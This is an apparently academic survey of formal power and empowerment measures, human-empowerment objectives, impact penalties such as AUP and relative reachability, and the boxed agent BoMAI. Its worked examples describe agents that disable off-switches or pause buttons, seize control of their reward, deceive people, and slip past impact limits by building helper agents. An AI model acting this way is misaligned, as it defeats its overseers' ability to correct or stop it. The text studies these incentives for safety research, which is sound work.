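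E_n(s) = max I(A₁, …, A_n ; S_n), over all distributions of action sequences.

Suppose an agent has two actions, and each produces its intended observation with probability 0.9 and the other action's observation with probability 0.1. If the agent uses both actions equally often, the observation carries 0.53 bits of information about the action. If it uses one of them 90% of the time, the observation carries 0.21 bits. Equal use maximizes this information, so the agent's one-step empowerment is 0.53 bits. Empowerment would be 1 bit if the actions were perfectly reliable and 0 if they had no effect on the observation.

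The maximising distribution serves only to score a state. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) stress in *Empowerment – an Introduction*, the standard account, that an agent driven by empowerment does not act according to this distribution. The agent moves to states where it could produce many different results, but it may never produce any of them. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) makes the same distinction between what an agent could do to its world and what it does.

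Empowerment includes only control whose effects the agent can perceive. You may be able to make a particular neuron in your brain fire, but if you never perceive the result, this adds nothing to your empowerment. An agent can therefore gain empowerment by improving its sensors. Klyubin and colleagues note that an agent in a dark world would keep its eyes if it could also produce a flash, even if the flash had no other use.

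### An open grid

In a deterministic world, n-step empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can bring about at step n. For example, suppose an agent observes its own position on an open five-by-five grid. At each step it can move in one of four directions or stay, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is.

| Steps | Cells in reach from the centre | Empowerment at the centre | Cells in reach from a corner | Empowerment in a corner |
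|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.32 bits | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| 2 | 13 | 3.70 bits | 6 | 2.58 bits |
| 4 | 25 | 4.64 bits | 15 | 3.91 bits |
| 6 | 25 | 4.64 bits | 22 | 4.46 bits |
| 8 | 25 | 4.64 bits | 25 | 4.64 bits |

The centre's lead grows from 0.74 bits at one step to 1.12 bits at two, and then shrinks. Opposite corners are eight moves apart, so from eight steps onwards every cell has the same empowerment. At a long enough horizon, empowerment is also equal across states in any finite deterministic world where the agent can stay put and can reach every state from every other. The differences in POWER across Harris's mazes also disappeared at long horizons.

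Irreversible moves can still reduce empowerment. The agent's long-run empowerment drops to 1.58 bits if it falls through a one-way door into a sealed room of three cells, and to zero if someone switches it off. An agent that can observe all 891 states of Thorstad's Dreamland has 9.8 bits, so high empowerment, like high POWER, does not imply influence over anyone else.

Klyubin and colleagues also allow empowerment to be measured over the whole sequence of observations instead of only the last one. On the grid, different routes to the same cell then count separately, and the number of routes grows by a factor of about 4.46 per step. In the long run, four times as many routes start at the centre as in a corner, so the centre's empowerment is 2 bits higher. This difference divided by the number of steps n tends to zero as n grows.

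### Where empowerment and POWER disagree

In an appendix, Turner and colleagues argue that POWER is a better measure than empowerment for MDPs. They object that empowerment requires an arbitrary choice of n, although the agent already has a discount rate. They also give three small environments in which they find empowerment's results counterintuitive.

In one of them, empowerment depends on whether n is even, so it has no limit as n grows. For example, suppose an agent starts at a hub with four rooms and must enter a room on one step and return to the hub on the next. It can be in any of the four rooms after an odd number of steps, which gives 2 bits of empowerment, but it is always at the hub after an even number, which gives 0. POWER avoids this problem because it averages over time. With independent uniform rewards between 0 and 1, the hub's POWER is (0.8 + 0.5γ)/(1 + γ), which tends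 to 0.65 as γ approaches 1.

The other two environments differ in whether an early choice fixes a later one. In a minimal version, the agent passes through a left or right corridor and then stays in a left or right room. In the first building, each corridor leads only to the room on its own side, while in the second, each leads to both rooms. Empowerment at the entrance is 1 bit in both buildings for every n, because the agent can be in either of two places after n steps. But if the left corridor and the right room hold the rewards, the agent can collect both only in the second building. With uniform rewards and γ = 0.5, POWER at the entrance is 0.617 in the first building and 0.667 in the second. At γ = 0.99 the difference is under 0.002, because the corridor's reward is a small part of the return.

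These cases are good objections to measuring only the last observation, but not to empowerment in general. If we count the whole sequence of observations, two steps give 1 bit in the first building and 2 bits in the second, and empowerment at the hub no longer falls back to zero. Turner and colleagues concede that an adjustment like this may work.

Unreliable control is a harder case for empowerment. Empowerment is 1 bit for a choice between two certain outcomes, and also 1 bit for a choice between two coin tosses with four different possible outcomes, because anyone who sees the outcome can tell which option the agent took. Counting whole sequences does not help here. POWER in the limit is 0.667 for the certain outcomes and 0.617 for the tosses. POWER is the better measure here, since someone who can only choose which coin to toss has less power in the ordinary sense.

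### Self-AIXI and power for its own sake

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that a very general learning agent seeks empowerment even when its designer does not reward it for doing so. They start from Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that predicts its own future actions instead of searching through all possible plans. Its prediction ζ is a mixture of policies whose weights it updates by Bayes' rule as it observes its own actions. It picks the action with the highest estimated value Q, assuming that it will then act as ζ predicts.

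Hayashi and Takahashi use a version with an extra term, in which the agent maximises

Q(h, a) − λ ln[ π*(a | h) / ζ(a | h) ],

where h is the history, π* is the optimal policy and λ sets the strength of the term. Averaged over the actions of π*, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(π*‖ζ), a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when ζ matches π*.

The link to empowerment comes from a method of approximation. Exact empowerment is hard to compute because it requires the probability of each action sequence given its outcome. Variational empowerment puts a guess in place of that probability. A wrong guess lowers the estimate, and the shortfall is again a Kullback–Leibler divergence. Hayashi and Takahashi identify the guess with ζ and the correct answer with π*, which gives

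variational empowerment = empowerment − expected sum of D(π*‖ζ) over the next k steps.

As the agent learns, ζ approaches the optimal policy π* and the divergence falls to zero. The paper concludes that becoming optimal and maximising empowerment are the same process.

Self-AIXI's designers proved that the expected gap between its value and that of AIXI's policy tends to zero if the true environment is among its hypotheses and its class of policies is rich enough. Hayashi and Takahashi argue that the extra term preserves this guarantee. Two agents with equal value may still act differently when several actions are equally good.

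The conclusion about empowerment does not follow. Lowering the divergence improves the agent's estimate of its control in its current state, but does not move it to a state with more control. In the fork with nine rooms, if the reward is 1 at Off and 0 elsewhere, AIXI goes to Off once it knows the map, and an agent that matches AIXI's value must do the same. Both the divergence and empowerment are zero at Off.

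The agent would also need to know the optimal policy π* to compute the extra term. With a positive λ, as in the definition, the term penalises the actions that π* favours more than ζ does. The paper's appendix makes λ negative and acknowledges that the term can have no effect on the decision when π* is deterministic.

Hayashi and Takahashi conclude more broadly that a universal agent may seek power for its own sake as well as for the reward it brings. They imagine two regions with the same short-term reward, one of which gives the agent more control. An agent that seeks empowerment prefers that region because it may discover valuable strategies there. But this reason is still instrumental, and a farsighted reward maximiser could prefer the region for the same reason.

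An explicit empowerment bonus would make an agent value power for its own sake. With a bonus of 0.1 per step for each bit of eight-step empowerment, an agent would give up as much as 0.46 of other reward per step to live on the open grid instead of in a sealed cell. It would do this at any discount rate above zero, whereas an instrumental motive depends on the horizon. Such an agent gets less ordinary reward than AIXI whenever empowerment and ordinary reward conflict. Hayashi and Takahashi suggest reducing the bonus over time so that ordinary reward eventually dominates. That would restore convergence to AIXI, but the separate motive for power would fade with the bonus.

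### Giving the control to people

Several researchers have proposed assistants that increase a person's empowerment instead of their own. This approach is attractive because the assistant never has to guess what the person wants. But the measure can reward control that nobody has any use for.

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, give an example in which a person has three steps and four possible goals. A robot can make either a board of seven switches or the controls for the four goals respond to the person. With the board, the person can flip one switch or wait at each step, which allows 8³ = 512 histories, or 9 bits. With the goal controls, the person can reach one of the four goals at one of three times, or reach no goal, which allows 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. A robot that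 maximises empowerment chooses the board, which leaves the person unable to attain any of the goals.

This calculation counts whole histories, the same adjustment that corrected the empowerment measure in the building with two corridors. Counting only final states leads to the same choice, since the board then gives 6 bits and the goal controls give 2.32. With whole histories, the board's advantage grows without limit as the horizon lengthens.

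An assistant that empowers its user can also disempower a bystander. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) attributes this to actions that raise the user's present and future empowerment while lowering the bystander's. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite experiments in which such an assistant reduced a bystander's empowerment in 27–56% of randomly generated environments.

### An objective based on human power

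In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham design an objective to avoid both problems. It brings goals back in, though not the person's actual goal. A goal is a set of states that a person might want to reach. The robot estimates the probability V_h(s, g) that person h would attain goal g from state s, for every g on a long list. The power of h, in bits, is

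W_h(s) = log₂ Σ_g V_h(s, g)^ζ.

Someone who can attain any of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits. The exponent ζ is greater than 1 to give reliable control more weight. At ζ = 2, a choice between two certain outcomes gives 1 bit and a choice between two coin tosses gives log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits, so the measure distinguishes the two choices, which empowerment could not.

The robot combines everyone's power into its own reward,

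U(s) = −( Σ_h 2^(−ξ·W_h(s)) )^η,

and values a state by the expected discounted sum of U. Each person contributes a shortage of power, which shrinks towards zero as that person gains options, so the robot gains most by helping those who have least. The parameter ξ sets the strength of this aversion to inequality, and η > 1 discourages the robot from trading power at one time for power at another.

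Finally, the robot maximises only softly, taking action a with probability proportional to (−Q(s, a))^(−β), where −Q is the expected future shortage after a. With β = 5, the value in Heitzig and Potham's locked-door experiment, an action with half the expected shortage of another is 32 times as likely to be chosen. They keep β finite because any such measure of power will miss some aspects of it, and full maximisation could drive those aspects to extremes. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that a robot can game the choice of the goal list, and they do not claim that any of the measures they study is a safe objective by itself.

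With ξ = 1, taking away one person's last choice between two options adds more to the total shortage than any gain to one other person can remove. This protection weakens as the number of beneficiaries grows. If three people have 1 bit each, their shortages add up to 1.5. The robot would rather leave one person with 0 bits and give the other two 3 bits each, because that lowers the total to 1.25. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, a 2026 paper by the same authors, derives a revised objective from axioms and shows that full protection against k beneficiaries requires 2^ξ ≥ k + 1. For eight billion people, ξ would have to be about 33.

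### What such a robot would do

The robot's model of people includes their habits and mistakes, which changes how it behaves. Suppose it can offer a person a menu of k options, each fulfilling a different goal, and the person picks the right one with probability e^b/(e^b + k − 1), where b measures rationality. The best menu has about (e^b − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, or about 19 when b = 3 and ζ = 2.

| Options offered | Chance of picking the right one | Power W | Empowerment |
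|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 1.80 bits | 2.32 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 bits | 4.25 bits |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 bits | 6.64 bits |

A robot that maximised empowerment would keep adding options.

The possibility of mistakes also gives the robot a reason to ask for confirmation. If a person gives the wrong command 10% of the time and has a discount rate of 0.99, the 2025 formula makes the robot ask for confirmation twice before it obeys. The 2026 paper also discounts the time taken by the successful round of questions, and its robot asks once.

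Heitzig and Potham also assume that people plan as if the robot will take the worst action it has not ruled out. This assumption rewards the robot for making commitments. If the robot leaves two buttons unlabelled and reacts to them according to a secret plan, the person presses at random and has −1 bit of power. If it commits to what each button does, a perfectly rational person has 1 bit.

One less welcome result is that an agent that maximises human power can have a reason to deceive people. In one example, two people each have a single goal, and each succeeds with probability 3/4 if both cooperate. If only one cooperates, the other succeeds for certain and the cooperator succeeds with probability 1/3. If neither cooperates, each succeeds with probability 1/6. When both have correct beliefs, one defects and the shortages add up to 10. The robot does better by making each believe that the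 other will defect, because both then cooperate and the total falls to 3.6.

The robot can also have a reason to withhold options. Suppose a person has power worth 100 certain goals, and the robot could supply a pill that causes a permanent coma. Having the pill available raises the person's power to 100 + v, where v is less than 1. The robot supplies the pill only if the person's chance of taking it at each step is less than about (1−γ)/γ · v/100². This threshold is about v/1,000,000 at γ = 0.99 and falls to zero as γ approaches 1. A sufficiently farsighted robot would therefore refuse to provide anything that carried a fixed risk of permanent disempowerment, however much the person wanted it.

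The robot may gain power for itself in the process. In another example, it opens boxes of switches, and people can read the labels on only a minority of them. It hands over the readable switches and keeps the rest, because handing over switches that people can't use would delay the next box. It ends up controlling more of the world than the person does. It uses its own switches only when it needs them to reach the next box.

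Heitzig and Potham expect the robot to accept a pause button in most cases but to disable a button that destroys it. The case for the pause button is weaker than they suggest. Suppose a person can attain 100 goals with the robot's help and x without it, and being able to pause the robot counts as one more goal. If the person keeps the robot paused 1% of the time, the average shortage with ξ = η = 1 is 0.99/101 + 0.01/(x + 1), compared with 1/100 without a button. The robot therefore leaves the button enabled only if x is at least about 50. If the person keeps it paused 10% of the time, x must be at least about 91. The paper's supplement gives a threshold of about 1 for a similar case, but its formula for comparing a pause button with no button gives about 49.

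The robot enables the destroy button only under much stricter conditions. At γ = 0.99, with a 0.1% chance per step that the person presses it, the person must be able to attain at least about 92 of the 100 goals alone. A more farsighted robot requires the person to be able to attain even more goals alone, because it gives more weight to the time after its destruction, when it can no longer help.

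## Penalties on impact, and what it means for impact to vanish

Heitzig and Potham's robot earns reward for the power it gives to people. An older approach leaves an agent's task as it is and subtracts a penalty for changing the world. In the version of Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, the agent maximises

U = u − μR,

where u is the utility of its task, R measures its impact and μ sets how much impact counts. They hoped that even a very powerful AI with a goal such as making paperclips would then make a few paperclips and otherwise leave the world alone.

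### Worlds with and without the agent

Impact is a difference, so measuring it requires a baseline. Armstrong and Levinstein compare the future given that the AI starts up (X) with the future given that it never does (¬X). Every action rearranges atoms, so no two such futures match exactly. They therefore describe a world by a long list of coarse variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and define

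R = max over v of | P(v | X) − P(v | ¬X) |,

where v is one complete set of values for all the variables.

Suppose there are ten variables and that, without the AI, each is an independent coin toss. Each of the 1,024 combinations then has a probability of about 0.001. If the AI fixes one variable, R is 0.001. If it fixes five, R is 0.03, and if it fixes all ten, R is 0.999. R is therefore tiny when the AI completely controls one variable, even one that people care about, but large when it controls almost all of them.

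Comparing probabilities also avoids penalizing accidents that nobody could foresee. In one of Armstrong and Levinstein's examples, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, whose vote then decides a very close election. The effect is large, but the AI could not have predicted it, so the probabilities hardly differ.

### Three baselines

In an MDP, the baseline is usually a state that the agent compares with its current one. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) introduces small gridworlds to show how the choice of baseline can go wrong.

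The simplest baseline is the starting state. It penalizes the agent for changes that people cause, so the agent has a reason to prevent them. In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person, and an agent with this baseline takes the dish off the belt.

The inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing from the start. Using it removes the agent's reason to interfere but can give it a reason to undo good work. In another gridworld, the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the intact vase is penalized as a deviation at every later step. To avoid that penalty, the agent puts the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward.

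The stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Each action is then penalized once, and undoing it later doesn't reduce the penalty. But this comparison can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt that will eventually break it, the vase is still intact one step later. To catch such effects, the agent can use a rollout, predicting what would follow if it did nothing for several more steps, both after the action and after skipping it.

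An agent should sometimes undo its own effects. In an example from *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), an agent goes shopping and leaves the front door open, and the wind knocks over a vase. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) points out that the stepwise baseline penalizes the agent for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards, so the penalty gives it no reason to close the door.

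Doing nothing can also be dangerous. If the agent is driving on a winding road, inaction means a crash, and Krakovna and colleagues note that the agent would then receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. A safer baseline would be to keep following the road, but such a policy is hard to define for every task.

### Attainable utility preservation

Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, measures impact by changes in what the agent could achieve. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁, …, R_N in addition to its task reward R. Let Q_i(s, a) be the discounted value of taking action a in state s and then acting optimally for R_i, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The definitions are

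Penalty(s, a) = Σ_i | Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅) |,

Scale(s) = Σ_i Q_i(s, ∅),

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s).

The weight λ plays the same role as μ. Dividing by the scale makes the penalty independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards. This choice of scale requires those rewards to be positive.

Suppose two auxiliary goals have values of 50 and 30 if the agent does nothing, and 45 and 32 if it acts. The penalty is 5 + 2 = 7 and the scale is 80. With λ = 0.67, taking the action subtracts 0.67 × 7/80, or about 0.06, from the task reward.

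The auxiliary goals can be random, and they need not include what the designers really want. Breaking factory equipment makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the one the designers failed to specify. If the agent preserves its ability to pursue many goals, the designers can correct the reward function before the damage is permanent.

The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses so that it discourages the agent from avoiding shutdown. If inaction would lead to shutdown, an agent that disables its off-switch becomes better able to achieve almost every auxiliary goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. Penalizing both gives the agent a reason to accept shutdown but not to shut itself down. However, the penalty also applies to welcome changes. Lindner and colleagues imagine an agent that finds a costless way to remove carbon dioxide from the air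 while doing its task, which an impact penalty would discourage.

### Five gridworlds

Turner and colleagues tested these choices in five small gridworlds:

- **Options:** the shortest route to the goal pushes a crate into a corner for good.
- **Damage:** the shortest route runs into a pacing human.
- **Correction:** the agent is shut down before it reaches the goal unless it disables the off-switch.
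- **Offset:** the agent earns its reward by rescuing a vase from a belt and should not put it back.
- **Interference:** a pallet is moving towards a human, and the agent should leave it alone.

Each trial used γ = 0.996, λ = 0.67 and 30 auxiliary reward functions, each of which gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1. The full AUP agent planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world and used rollouts. "Model-free AUP" learned by trial and error and compared only a single step.

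| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Full AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Model-free AUP | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |

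Model-free AUP fails Correction because an agent that waits for one step can still disable the switch on the next. Disabling the switch and waiting therefore have almost the same value for every auxiliary goal. Turner and colleagues calculate that, for an auxiliary goal of staying switched on, the penalty for disabling the switch is 1 before weighting and scaling, instead of 1/(1−γ), which is 250 here.

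Five random auxiliary functions were enough for good results in the Options environment. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that the optimal values of different goals tend to rise and fall together.

### SafeLife

The gridworlds have at most dozens of states. SafeLife is a much larger test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours, so a small disturbance can spread. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) states that AUP needed further research before it could be applied to large, changing environments. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tried to apply it to such environments in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020).

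Their agents earned reward for building grey patterns or removing red ones, and nothing for leaving green patterns alone. The researchers measured side effects by comparing the green cells at the end of an episode with where they would have been without the agent. A neural network trained on 100,000 frames of random exploration compressed each observation to one number, which served as the only auxiliary reward. The penalty was the average absolute change in auxiliary value, without the scale term. The weight λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1 during training, and γ was 0.97.

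The table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm, PPO, trained without a penalty.

| Task | Task reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy | higher | 28% of PPO's |
| Remove patterns | about equal | about 75% |
| Build patterns, more green cells | lower | 63% |
| Build patterns, new cells appearing at random | 111% of PPO's | 39% |

A cruder penalty on every cell that differed from its initial state reduced side effects more than AUP did on two of the three static tasks. But agents trained with it usually earned no reward on the task where new cells appear at random and the world changes by itself.

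These results show that AUP can work outside toy worlds, but they don't fully explain why. One auxiliary function worked better than four or eight, which surprised the researchers. They also ran the main comparison on the levels used for training. When they raised the final λ to 0.5, the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving.

### Relative reachability

The main alternative to AUP counts states instead of goals. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as the largest expected value of γ^N that any policy can achieve, where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y. Relative reachability is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline b:

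d(s; b) = (1/|S|) · Σ_y max( Reach(b; y) − Reach(s; y), 0 ).

A penalty for making states unreachable is larger when the agent pushes a box into a corner than when it pushes the box along a wall, because the corner cuts off more states. A simpler penalty that depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline is the same for both moves if neither is fully reversible.

In Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, relative reachability and attainable utility both performed almost perfectly with the stepwise baseline. However, the researchers chose the penalty weight for each environment using a performance score hidden from the agent. A designer facing an unknown side effect would not have that score.

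With γ = 1, reachability is the probability of ever getting to a state, so only irreversible losses count. The distinction between reversible and irreversible losses is similar in AUP as its horizon grows.

### What a long horizon does to the penalty

Suppose that the state after an action and the state after inaction can each reach the other in k steps with certainty. The bound on differences in POWER from Proposition 5.5 then applies to each auxiliary goal separately. With auxiliary rewards between 0 and 1, and without the factor that turns total value into reward per step, it becomes

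| V_i(s) − V_i(s′) | ≤ (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ) < k when k is at least 2.

For k = 1, the bound is 1 at every discount rate.

The loss from an irreversible action has no such limit. If the action lowers the best average reward the agent can attain from 0.9 to 0.5, the agent loses about 0.4 at every later step, or 0.4/(1−γ) in total.

| γ | Change reversible in one step, at most | Change reversible in ten steps, at most | Irreversible change of 0.4 per step |
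|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 6.5 | 4 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 9.6 | 40 |
| 0.999 | 1 | 10.0 | 400 |

A short-sighted agent may be penalized more for moving a crate that it can put back than for destroying something permanently, whereas a farsighted agent is penalized far more for the destruction.

The figures 0.9 and 0.5 are the POWER of Hub and Off at the fork with nine rooms. With random auxiliary rewards, the average penalty for going to one of these states when inaction leads to the other is about 0.418/(1−γ). This is slightly higher than the 0.4/(1−γ) implied by the difference in POWER, because gains for some goals do not cancel losses for others. Turner proves in his dissertation that the average absolute change is at least as large as the change in average optimal value, so a large change in POWER always produces a large expected penalty.

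Large gains are harder to produce than large losses. Suppose inaction leaves the agent in the same state s. Everything it can do after action a was already possible from s, so Q_i(s, a) ≤ V_i(s). If it waits one step, it can still follow its best plan, so Q_i(s, ∅) ≥ γV_i(s). The gain is therefore at most

V_i(s) − γV_i(s) = (1−γ)V_i(s) ≤ 1.

An agent that could seize a valuable position at any time thus incurs no larger a penalty for each step towards it than for ordinary movement. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 per step at the end of a hundred-step road and nothing elsewhere. Walking the road incurs a total penalty of 63 at γ = 0.99 and 95 at γ = 0.999, and the total never exceeds 100 for any γ. AUP penalises a large gain heavily only if the agent would lose the opportunity by waiting, as it would when someone is about to switch it off. Rollouts help only if the opportunity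 disappears during the period they cover.

### Choosing the weight

The penalty for an irreversible change grows as γ approaches 1, so the same λ deters the agent more. Without the scale term, an irreversible change of 0.4 adds a total penalty of about 40λ at γ = 0.99. The agent accepts the change for a single reward of 1 only if λ is below about 0.025. At γ = 0.999, the threshold is 0.0025. If a designer lengthens the horizon without changing λ, an agent with a one-time reward may therefore stop doing its task.

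A lasting reward gives a different result, because its value grows with the horizon too. If the change brings r extra reward at every later step, the agent accepts it when r > 0.4λ, whatever the horizon. At λ = 0.1, any extra reward of more than 0.04 per step is enough.

The scale term stops the penalty from growing with the horizon. If doing nothing leaves an attainable average reward of 0.9, a loss of 0.4 incurs a penalty of about 0.44λ at any long horizon, while the penalty for reversible moves shrinks towards zero. But the penalty for losing all auxiliary ability is now at most λ, and the value of a lasting reward still grows without limit. With the gridworld settings of λ = 0.67 and γ = 0.996, about 0.003 extra reward per step would outweigh the penalty for losing almost all auxiliary ability, if that reward arrived without further action. This could not show up in the gridworld experiments,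 because their tasks gave a single reward of 1. In those tasks, an agent with λ above 1 never ended an episode by reaching the goal, since doing so earned 1 − λ.

A designer can start with a very high penalty weight and lower it until the agent does something useful. Turner and colleagues thought this could reduce the risk of deploying an agent that was not cautious enough. Armstrong and Levinstein had already warned that a designer might lower the weight, μ, a million times with no effect, and that the next reduction might make the agent behave dangerously.

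There may be no safe value of the penalty weight μ. Suppose a careful plan has utility 0.5 and impact 4, and a reckless plan has utility 1 and impact 6. The careful plan is better than doing nothing only if μ < 1/8, but the reckless plan is better than the careful one whenever μ < 1/4. As μ falls, the agent switches from doing nothing directly to the reckless plan at μ = 1/6, so lowering μ in smaller steps would not lead it to choose the careful plan. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) notes that AUP offers no principled way to choose its weight λ for a desired level of safety, and instead adjusts the weight during use according to observed harm.

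### Many small steps

An agent might try to avoid the penalty by dividing a large change into small ones. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, an early blog post on AUP, explains why this does not lower the total. If an auxiliary value goes from x to y and then to z,

| x − z | ≤ | x − y | + | y − z |.

A loss of 40 in one step and a hundred losses of 0.4 therefore have the same total penalty. But a rule that only forbade steps with a penalty above 1 would allow all the small losses. Discounting also favours delay, since at γ = 0.99 the hundred small penalties have a present value of only 25.

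The sum protects only against changes that appear in the agent's own values, Q_i. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) describes Stuart Armstrong's argument that an agent can evade a limit on its own gains by building a second agent it does not control. The second agent's abilities do not enter the first one's Q_i. Persuading a person to act for it could have the same effect. A measure based on the state of the world, such as Armstrong and Levinstein's list of variables, also covers changes made by helpers, but Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that many AIs, each with a low impact, could together have a large one.

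### Four meanings of vanishing impact

"Vanishing impact" can mean several things for an agent that runs forever. The following distinction clarifies the term but is not a published standard. Let I_t be the impact of the agent's action at step t, compared with doing nothing at that step.

1. **Impact per step goes to zero.** I_t approaches 0 as t grows.
2. **Total impact stays finite.** The sum I₁ + I₂ + I₃ + … has a finite limit.
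3. **The effect of each action fades.** For every action, the difference it makes to the world approaches zero as time passes.
4. **The incentive disappears.** The extra value the agent can get from having further impact, compared with its best plan that has none, approaches zero.

If total impact stays bounded, impact per step must vanish, but impact per step can also vanish while the total grows without bound. For example, if I_t = 1/t, the total is about 7.5 after a thousand steps and 14.4 after a million, and it keeps growing past any limit. If I_t = 1/t², the total never exceeds about 1.64.

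An agent can cause a disaster even if its total impact is finite. Suppose it floods a valley at step 1 and does nothing afterwards, so the valley stays under water. With the stepwise baseline, its impact is zero at every later step, because doing nothing at those steps would not have drained the valley, and its total impact is therefore finite.

The table shows how five agents differ. The two paving agents earn 1 for every step on which they pave any land at all.

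| Agent | Per-step impact vanishes | Total is finite | Each effect fades | Incentive disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paves 1/t hectares at step t, permanently | yes | no | no | no |
| Paves 1/t² hectares at step t, permanently | yes | yes | no | no |
| Floods a valley once and has nothing more to gain | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Earns reward for walking on a beach, where the tide removes each footprint | no | no | yes | no |
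| Breaks a cup at every step, though an equally good route avoids them | no | no | no | yes |

The walker example shows that the world can stay disturbed even when each effect fades. If each footprint counts as 1 when new and loses a tenth of its remaining value at every step, the total disturbance to the beach levels off at 10. The last agent gains nothing from breaking the cups, but its reward gives it no reason to avoid them either.

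Naiff and Goel describe a penalty, proposed in 2022 by Charlie Griffin and colleagues, that favours temporary effects. At each step the agent is penalised by γd(s_{t+1}) − d(s_t), where d is the distance from the baseline. Returning to the baseline makes this term negative, which offsets earlier penalties. If the agent starts at the baseline, the discounted penalties add up to γᵀd(s_T), which depends only on the final state. The penalty for permanent changes is therefore very weak in long episodes. At γ = 0.99, the total after 1,000 steps is only about 0.004% of the final distance from the baseline, and if the episode never ends, the total shrinks to zero for any bounded distance.

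AUP guarantees none of the four properties. An agent that receives high reward at every step can incur a movement penalty at every step forever, and it can make an irreversible change if the reward is high enough. *Towards a New Impact Measure* comes closer to the second property by giving the agent a fixed budget and counting past penalties against it. But the budget resets each period, so the total penalty can still grow without bound.

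An impact penalty also discourages the agent from having an impact without removing its original reason for having one. If the penalty's weight is too low, or the agent finds a kind of influence that the penalty does not measure, the agent acts on its original incentive. Cohen and colleagues' guarantee of unambitiousness concerns the fourth meaning, but only for influence on the world outside the agent's room.

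## An agent that learns to be indifferent to outside power

An impact penalty leaves in place an agent's reason for wanting outside influence. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) tried to remove that reason in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*. Their agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), learns about its world much as AIXI does, but it maximises reward one episode at a time and works in a sealed room. Cohen and colleagues restated the design in 2021 with a fully specified prior.

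### Why a long-lived agent would want control of its reward

Designers can use reward to get a task done only if doing the task earns the agent more reward than anything else it could do. Cohen and colleagues argue that this condition fails for a sufficiently capable, long-lived agent, because it could earn more by taking control of its reward, as in the example of AIXI and the key. They do not regard this as a malfunction, since a reward maximiser is supposed to find the policy with the most reward.

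Suppose an agent earns 0.8 per step by doing its task. Taking control of its reward would earn nothing for 1,000 steps and 1 per step afterwards. An agent that maximizes expected total reward over T steps should take control if T − 1,000 > 0.8T, which means T > 5,000. If the attempt has a 10% chance of failing and leaving the agent with nothing, the threshold rises to 9,000 steps. As T grows, the highest risk of failure the agent would accept approaches 20%.

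If the agent counts only the reward within a 100-step episode, this plan earns nothing and the task earns 80. But an agent that could take control in ten steps would earn 90 in the same episode, so the design also relies on the sealed room to prevent quick plans.

BoMAI runs on a computer in a room with a human operator. At each step it prints text, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The operator can press a button to open the door, but this first ends the episode, and every remaining step gets a reward of 0. The argument assumes that no information leaves the room while the door is closed.

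BoMAI can therefore affect the outside world only through the operator, and only after it has collected all the reward it is trying to maximise. If it persuades the operator to leave at step 10 of 100 to carry out some plan, it loses the last 90 rewards, and the plan's success cannot restore them. The same is true of an episode of 10,000 steps. BoMAI can still gain from power inside the room, such as influence over the operator.

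### The algorithm

At the start of each episode, BoMAI selects the world-model with the highest posterior weight and follows the policy that maximises the expected sum of the episode's m rewards under that model. AIXI instead averages over all its world-models. In the earlier example of the road and the signpost, where world-model A ends up with a weight of 0.75, AIXI expects a reward of 1.05 per step at the end of the road, while BoMAI would plan using A alone and expect 1.1.

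In some episodes a human mentor, who is a different person from the operator, chooses all the actions. This addresses a weakness of AIXI, which can avoid exploring forever because it expects the alternatives to be worse. In the post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen (2019) explains that BoMAI does not do its own exploring because an agent curious enough to learn everything would have to try killing everyone to check whether that brought high reward.

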